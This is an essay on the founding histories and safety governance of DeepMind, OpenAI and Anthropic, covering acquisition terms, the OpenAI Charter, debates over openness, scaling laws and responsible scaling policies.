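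In Mallaby's account, Hassabis eventually came to believe that formal structures matter less than taking part in important decisions. He had a motive to believe this, since he had just failed to get the formal structure he wanted, but the argument is serious. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss its chief executive. When it did so in November 2023, it had to take him back within days because the staff and the main investor supported him.

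### Google's promises when they became expensive

Google left DeepMind fairly free for about nine years. It let the company stay in London, ignore products and spend years on problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for the protein work. Judged only by its first five years, the sale would have seemed a success to a founder. Hodson concluded in 2019 that Google had "not interfered much", with one exception.

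The exception was DeepMind Health, a division Suleyman set up in February 2016. Its app, Streams, warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app used private medical records, Suleyman appointed an independent panel to review the work and promised that patient data would "at no stage" be linked to Google's accounts or products. One panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. The panel's chair disagreed and said its members were unusually free to speak in public.

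In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use patient data in other products, so the promise may technically have been kept. But the panel had no power to stop the transfer, and it seems that the man who had made the promise didn't either.

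The same thing happened to the core research once it mattered to Google's business. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's search engine had a new competitor. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. According to Knowles, Pichai demanded that DeepMind switch to building a large language model, and Hassabis agreed, although he thought AI should be used for problems such as disease and climate change.

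The merger gave Hassabis far more people, computers and influence over Google than a spin-out would have, which supports his view about having a seat at the table. It also made the 2014 agreement even harder to apply. The Ethics Board was to control DeepMind's core AGI technology, but the merged lab develops Gemini, Google's main AI model, which is built into Google's products. Neither company has said whether the agreement is still in force.

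The ban on weapons is nearly as obscure, because nobody has published the clause. Google publicly promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, in a post co-signed by Hassabis, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind in the eleven years after Google bought DeepMind, but his position of influence there may also have changed his views, much as Glover warned that a job might change the scientist who takes it.

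DeepMind is only one case, and a company with a different owner might have done better, but the pattern of its dealings with Google is fairly clear. The founders had the most bargaining power in January 2014, when several rich buyers wanted the company, and they used it to get promises about a technology that did not yet exist. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and chips, and their main remaining threat was to leave with their staff. Google kept its promises for as long as doing so required little sacrifice. A careful lab in that position needs terms that bind before the technology becomes valuable, that name a measurable trigger, and that someone other than the two parties can enforce. As far as the public record shows, DeepMind had none of these.

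The founders' arrangement changed again in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In messages to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the move as Hassabis's own decision, made so he could concentrate on "the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over Gemini's development and the lab's frontier research, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis will advise both men.

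Hassabis wrote in his message that AGI felt "close at hand". Under the original plan, the lab would now slow down and finish the work in seclusion. In his own message on the same page, Pichai told the staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis had not given up on slowing down. Three weeks earlier, he had asked the United States to set up a body that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

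## Why did OpenAI's founders start a rival to DeepMind?

DeepMind's founders wanted one careful lab with a long lead. In 2015, another group who feared AGI decided to compete with DeepMind. Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of their private emails public, so their reasoning is unusually easy to follow.

### Altman's first answer

In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, because most goals can make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to the way people wash their hands without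 wishing the bacteria any harm.

The follow-up post appeared in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked every government to regulate the technology. His suggestions included:

- Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do.
- Past a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network, and a person should approve each round of self-improvement.
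- The first superhuman machine should harm nobody, watch for others like it without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Governments should pay for safety research.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third suggestion. He was not worried that a little regulation would let another country develop advanced AI first, because American companies were so far ahead. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts. All three had attended MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting.

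Neither post proposes that Altman or his friends should build the machine. He proposed that to Musk about twelve weeks later.

### Puerto Rico and the quarrel with Page

Musk already knew the people at DeepMind and had invested in the company. In January 2015 he went to a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico. DeepMind's three founders were there, along with Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Ilya Sutskever, who then worked at Google. Musk and the DeepMind founders, who would soon be rivals, signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that Musk also gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

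Musk usually says he started OpenAI because of a quarrel with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. According to The New York Times, the two argued in front of other guests at Musk's 44th birthday party in the summer of 2015. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and then many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw.

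Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, and by then Altman had already proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan. If the newspaper has the date right, the quarrel cannot have started the project, although it may have made Musk more determined. Isaacson's date fits better with Musk's attempt to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. Musk and Page often talked about AI safety late into the night at Page's house, so they may well have had the same quarrel more than once.

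### The emails of May and June 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so people, pay them as a successful start-up would, and use some kind of nonprofit to make the technology belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation".

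Altman didn't say what was wrong with Google or claim that his own group would be more careful. Google's main AGI lab was DeepMind, whose founders shared his fear that AI could cause human extinction, so a new rival risked displacing a careful competitor. A stronger argument would have been that Google owned DeepMind and could overrule Hassabis, as it eventually did.

Altman still talked about AI as a mortal danger. In an interview reported on 6 June in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015), he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He added that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to safety research.

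On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

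In the blog posts, Altman had mainly feared a machine that nobody controlled, but the June plan dealt mostly with the danger of the wrong people controlling one. He had not abandoned the first fear, and his March post had already mentioned malicious users, but his emphasis had changed greatly in under four months. The two fears have nearly opposite remedies, because the first is a reason to want a few slow developers and the second is a reason to want many competing ones.

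The plan also left a few people with a good deal of power. Four of the five proposed governors were technology billionaires, and the public would have had no say in choosing any of them.

Altman had proposed regulation as a remedy in March, and he and Musk had been working on a public letter about it. Altman now suggested holding the letter back until the lab was under way, when he could release it with a message that starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. OpenAI launched on 11 December, four months after Musk had heard DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting, and the announcement did not mention regulation.

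### Many AIs or one

In a draft opening for the announcement, Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible "as an extension of all individual human wills", and Altman kept the idea. At the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked both men whether this would help someone like Dr. Evil, the film villain. Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

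Whether this works depends on how easy it is to stop an attack. Suppose a million people have a powerful AI, one in ten thousand of them tries to do something terrible with it, and other people's AIs stop 99% of the attempts. A hundred people try, and on average one succeeds. If the defenders stop 99.99% of attempts, the chance that anyone succeeds drops to about 1%. For an attack that is much easier to start than to stop, such as releasing a new virus, a defence that good may be impossible. If only one person had the AI, that person could do more harm than any one of the million, but there would be no one else to worry about.

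### The objection to openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that its founders were worrying about the wrong danger. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because someone would have learned to control one.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers understand the stakes and join the careful side. If Dr. Good then publishes his team's discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while the careful team is still testing, so the timing would depend on the most careless person in the world.

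The danger is greatest if there is a "hard takeoff", a very quick jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Alexander had two main reasons to expect one. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to get from those hominids to humans with nuclear weapons. Human brains also face limits that computers do not, such as having to fit through the birth canal. Once researchers had the basic principles, adding computing power might be enough to produce the jump.

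The table shows how the case for openness changes with the two factors Alexander thought mattered most. He did not separately discuss the combination of slow progress and difficult control, so that entry extends his argument.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow | Openness helps prevent a monopoly. | Openness helps careless developers, but people have time to notice failures and correct them. |
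| Progress is sudden | Openness could help a villain seize power before anyone can respond. | Openness lets the most careless developer cause a catastrophe. |

Alexander then asked what openness was supposed to prevent. Microsoft had dominated personal computing with Windows, but competitors eventually caught up, and governments can break up monopolies. He argued that even if Google secretly built an AI and took over the world, that would not be on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race. He dismissed this risk too quickly, because a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also be an existential catastrophe.

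His evidence for a hard takeoff has also held up poorly. He imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. AI did prove the hypothesis, but almost eleven years after he wrote, and after many generations of steadily better models. So far the world has been nearer to the top row of the table, where openness does least harm. That may not hold over the next few years, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI.

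Other people concerned about safety were divided. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) wrote that it was probably good for developers to be open about their goals and safety methods. But he thought sharing source code and scientific results could make the race closer just before advanced AI arrives, until any team that delayed to take precautions would fall behind.

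*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* extends the objection to OpenAI's existence. It argues that a close competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that publishing results helps create more competitors that may care less about safety.

### Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to the other founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He summarised the objection fairly and largely accepted it. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in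 the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

Three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In March 2016 Greg Brockman prepared an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. But people who had joined or praised the lab because of its openness had not heard that the openness was temporary and partly meant to attract them.

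Sutskever's plan works only if a lab recognises that it is getting close to building advanced AI before it publishes the crucial result, because it cannot take a paper back. In the hard takeoff that Alexander feared, the lab might get no warning.

His reply also undid much of the founders' plan for preventing tyranny. Nobody needs to trust OpenAI if everyone has the technology, but if OpenAI keeps it and shares only the benefits, whoever controls OpenAI decides what the benefits are and who gets them. In 2017, the founders had to settle who would have that control.

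### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought a nonprofit could not pay for the computing power they needed. On 21 July, after Musk had forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman outlined a plan for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, with two question marks for the date. Musk wrote "This is the triggering event" on 11 August, the night of OpenAI's Dota 2 victory.

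OpenAI (2024) published its account of the negotiations while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit, so it had an incentive to choose documents that made him look bad. But it printed the main emails at length, and they support the outline of its account. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the company. According to OpenAI, he also said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

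In late August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, noted that Sutskever and Brockman could accept Musk having near-full control of the company for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on it. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk told Zilis that this was very annoying and that Sutskever and Brockman should go and start a company.

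In mid-September Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four members, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited to join the board was truly against them, they should probably lose.

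Adding a board member required the agreement of all but one of the existing members, so any two could stop the board from growing. Musk would have appointed four of the seven members and could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. His promise to give up control therefore depended on his later consent.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", from himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but they had concluded from the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. He had also said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

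Musk had apparently argued that they could always leave. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual. They then reminded him why OpenAI existed:

- Its goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".
- Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and they shared his fear.
- It was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

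The objection to one person controlling AGI holds even if nobody has bad intentions, and it applies equally to whoever raises it. Musk had complained in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Hassabis did favour a single leading project. But at the time of this email, DeepMind's founders were trying to get a board on which they would hold only three of nine seats, while Musk was asking for four of the first seven at OpenAI. On paper, Hassabis was offering to accept tighter limits than Musk, who had helped start OpenAI to stop him from controlling AGI.

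Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Six years later Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss him.

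They also admitted that they had gone along with Musk's terms partly because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years. It had seemed arrogant to imagine winning, so they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", even though the two had spent almost two years building a lab on the premise that it matters who succeeds.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and the talks ended there.

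Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, emailed Musk a new argument against openness. If OpenAI could not match Google's spending but continued to publish, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Publishing was meant to prevent a monopoly, but it could strengthen the company most likely to have one. Musk forwarded the email and called Karpathy "exactly right". Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

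### A promise to stop competing

Brockman had answered Musk's complaints on 31 January by calling "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that to keep it, they should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and make clear that they would not destroy the world in a close race. Brockman thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, but no one had done so by 2021 or has since.

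OpenAI made the idea of giving way in a race its policy that spring, in the OpenAI Charter. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. By 18 April, Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's policy director, was presenting the Charter to Congress as the document that governed how the organisation approached its mission.

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

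This promise does more than anything else in the founding documents to address the harm that a new lab can do. It resembles the merging of teams that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended. A lab that would really drop out near the end could gain influence without adding a competitor at the most dangerous moment. An OpenAI executive proposed a similar arrangement to Hassabis over dinner around 2019, which is some evidence that people at OpenAI meant it.

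However, the wording leaves OpenAI to decide which projects share its values, which are cautious enough and how likely they are to succeed. Its founders had started the lab because they did not want DeepMind to win, so they already had a reason to decide that DeepMind did not qualify. The promise also applies only if another project gets close "before we do", so OpenAI can keep competing if it is level with its rivals, or thinks it is.

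But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Staying there takes money, staff and computers, and the people who provide them expect the lab to keep going, so a promise to stop becomes harder to keep every year.

### The promise in 2026

OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the promise, and the Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the whole Charter, including the promise, as having survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. But it lists the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, once someone develops it, as lost. That right was the closest thing left to the foundation Altman had described to Musk in June 2015.

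But the promise is no longer among the principles OpenAI emphasises. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) noted that none of them includes stepping aside for another project. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that these five principles guide its work.

In the nearest replacement, which is weaker, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, which might do more good than one lab dropping out. But he does not say what would trigger such a period or commit OpenAI to giving up its own project.

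The founders' fear of concentrated power has persisted. Altman still warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Brockman write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which reflects the older fear of losing control of a machine.

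OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the Charter's condition. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, and DeepMind is among the labs that could build it, then DeepMind may be close to meeting that condition now.

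## Why did a group leave OpenAI to found Anthropic?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a race that left no time for safety. Over the next two years, its own safety team helped show that AI models could be made much more capable simply by making them bigger. Several leaders of that work resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021.

Dario Amodei's team built larger models partly for safety reasons, which Anthropic's seven founders described in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation the company published. The team studied scaling partly because it thought forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously. It also hoped that language models would have to absorb much of what people value, because they learn from human writing. And it wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns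 to give the kind they prefer. The early models weren't capable enough for that to work, so the team made them bigger.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes by predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released a 124-million-parameter version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

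*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the nine months. Its staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but few had plans and even fewer had the skill to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. Outside partners studied whether readers could recognise the model's text and how terrorists might exploit the model.

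The delay could also work only until others reproduced GPT-2, which students in Munich and at Brown University did independently. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a determined person, because OpenAI had already described how the model worked. Other developers can have much less time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and that someone leaked the model 12 days later.

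### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's error changes as it grows. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough text, the results followed a power law:

L = (N꜀/N)^0.076

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and N꜀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, since 2^(−0.076) is about 0.95.

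The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and about 1.60 for one with 175 billion parameters, the size OpenAI chose for its next model. A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), so the larger model would give it about a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the smaller one.

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The design of the network mattered far less. Making a model much deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, changed its loss by only a few percent.

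These laws predict a model's error on text, but they don't give the loss at which it will be able to write software or deceive its users. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Hoffmann and colleagues with finding a better way, in 2022, to divide compute between a larger model and more data, and adds that nobody is sure why the power law holds.

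### GPT-3 and the closing window

OpenAI soon tested the law on a model more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss kept falling roughly along the earlier trend. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from more parameters and data. Several expected much larger models to learn even better.

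Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Amodei had pushed for the jump in size. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best available chips, when researchers still called a model large if they trained it on a few dozen. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Some colleagues doubted this would work, and others preferred to grow gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have a lead and time to make the model safe.

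This was a small version of DeepMind's plan for a long lead, and it had the same weakness. Amodei could build the model but did not control its release. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

Predictable progress made the danger more urgent. Earlier founders had relied on forecasts and comparisons with the brain, but Amodei's group had a measured curve of how models improved as they grew, and following it took money more than new ideas. "Anyone can build it if they have enough money," Amodei told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for *Time*. The curve did not show that models became safer as they grew.

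The second was the cost of entry. Each step along the curve needs several times more compute, so catching up would get harder for a new lab every year. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the group was "on a clock". In *Building Anthropic*, a founder recalls thinking in 2020 that they would reach a "point of no return" if they didn't act soon. This deadline was partly for becoming a competitor, since the scaling laws are good evidence that competing would get more expensive, but not evidence of when the world would lose its chance to make AI safe.

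### Two accounts of the split

In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei attributes his departure to two beliefs that a group at OpenAI held more strongly than most of their colleagues. They believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling was not enough, because extra compute doesn't by itself determine what a model values. The group also trusted one another and wanted to work together.

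His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told an audience at Stanford that they were "running towards something versus running away from something". McDowell (2026), introducing the recording, also quotes her as saying that the aim was an organisation that put safety and responsibility first. But in *Building Anthropic* one of the founders says that they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it", which sounds more like running away.

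The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises a later investigation by Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer. Hagey found plenty of evidence for the official explanation that the group left over safety, but also found a long quarrel between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman that may have contributed. Early on, they disagreed about whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which Amodei considered unacceptable and Brockman did not. Later they fought over the language models. Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the work, and felt he was missing out on recognition and important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

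According to Hao, several of those who left had told board members that Altman let people think they had a say in decisions he had already made, including the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. She also thinks Amodei wanted more control over AI development for himself.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The group believed in scaling and in separate work on safety | Dario Amodei, on the record, to Fortune |
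| They wanted a company with safety at the front | Daniela Amodei, on the record, at Stanford |
| They thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on products | Reported as fact by Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, with no source named for it |
| Dario Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman | One unnamed person, to Perrigo |
| He and Brockman fought over control and credit | Hagey, with no sources named in The Decoder's summary |
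| Altman misled colleagues about decisions | Unnamed people, to Hao |

The founders have spoken on the record about the flattering reasons for their departure, but most of the other claims come from unnamed people. Dario Amodei declined to comment when Perrigo asked whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. The founders have an obvious interest in saying they left on principle, while former colleagues may have an interest in blaming ego.

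The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because if a company might build AGI, whether its leaders keep their word is a safety question. Ilya Sutskever and Brockman had raised a similar doubt about Altman's motives in 2017. But people in a power struggle also find it easy to believe that the world would be safer if they won. Good evidence that Altman was untrustworthy would be a reason to leave OpenAI or warn its board, but starting another lab would need further justification.

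At least one founder, Chris Olah, felt this difficulty. Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, says in *Building Anthropic* that he was reluctant to leave because he "didn't know that it was good for the world to have more AI labs". After the group left, he argued for a long time for starting a nonprofit devoted to safety research. He says they started a company instead because they were honest about the constraints. A nonprofit would have struggled to pay for large models, as OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017.

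### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and might not go well. It concedes that most people who have made such claims about their own work were wrong, "often laughably so".

Anthropic's case for building advanced AI begins with research. It argues that some dangers will appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, as had been true of human feedback. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but in principle they wouldn't need to own a lab if existing companies gave them that access. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and did not like how its leaders made decisions.

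Amodei told Perrigo that the right strategy depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, Anthropic should press ahead and focus on preventing misuse. If it is hard, the company should look for technical breakthroughs. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic should collect "very strong evidence" and warn governments of a clear and present danger. He said in 2024 that such a warning would not yet be credible. It would also be difficult for a company to give, because it would have to announce that its main product should not exist.

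The other part of the case is influence on other labs, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic succeeds in business while taking precautions, customers, regulators and potential employees will push other labs to take them too. Jack Clark, another founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". In the founders' conversation, they compare their methods to seat belts and say everyone else is welcome to copy them.

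Olah adds that cautious people who "nobly fail" leave the decisions to people who don't care about safety. John Baez had raised a similar worry with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive because it hardly discusses incentives. He wrote that the founders, investors and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a proper defence. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

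His second question has a partial answer. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that many businesses chose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because they found it reliable and hard to trick into harmful answers. Rivals have a clear reason to match that. But the market rewards precautions that protect the customer, such as reducing invented facts for a bank, much more than precautions whose benefits mostly go to everyone else, such as preventing an AI takeover. For example, if a lab delayed a model by six months, the whole world would benefit a little, but the lab would lose customers to a competitor.

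Seat belts are a fair comparison for this reason too. Volvo let other carmakers copy its three-point belt in 1959, but American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and most Americans did not wear them until states began requiring it in 1984.

### Claude held back

Anthropic's first serious test came in 2022, when it had about 50 employees and had trained a chatbot more capable than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to keep testing it inside the company because he did not want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was not totally clear-cut.

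The decision is good evidence that the founders were willing to give up money and fame, at least while the company was small. It delayed a race by about three months. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In 2022, Anthropic set an example of a careful company losing the market to a faster one, which is the opposite of what a race to the top requires.

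Anthropic had continued to use Claude for research, so it delayed the release but not development, as Amodei had wanted to do with GPT-3. It did something similar in 2026, when it withheld a Mythos-class model from general release because of what the model could do in cyberwarfare. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that releasing it would be irresponsible until people had patched the relevant software weaknesses, although customers wanted it. She said that safety and business had been completely aligned until recently, and that the tension between them was now "about time".

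Anthropic explained in *Core views* that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some supporters took this to mean that the company would never release a model that led the field. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Impressions from private conversations are hard to verify, but Anthropic clearly became less reluctant to release a leading model.

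### Did rivals copy the safety policy?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei had begun discussing the idea in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. At first they considered stopping at a fixed level of capability until researchers solved certain safety problems, but they settled on a series of thresholds. As a model approaches each threshold, the company tests it for dangerous abilities. If the model has them, the company must have stronger protections in place before going on.

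OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top, and the founders cite them. The founders also say that other labs quickly copied Anthropic in setting up a team to test for severe security risks.

It's harder to show that competition caused the copying. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to set out their policies on this subject. Christiano had also developed the idea outside Anthropic, because he and Amodei thought rivals would be less likely to adopt something that came from one company. So an independent researcher and a government did some of the work that, according to the theory, a frontier lab should do. Anthropic still made a useful contribution by going first and showing that a company could operate under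 such a policy.

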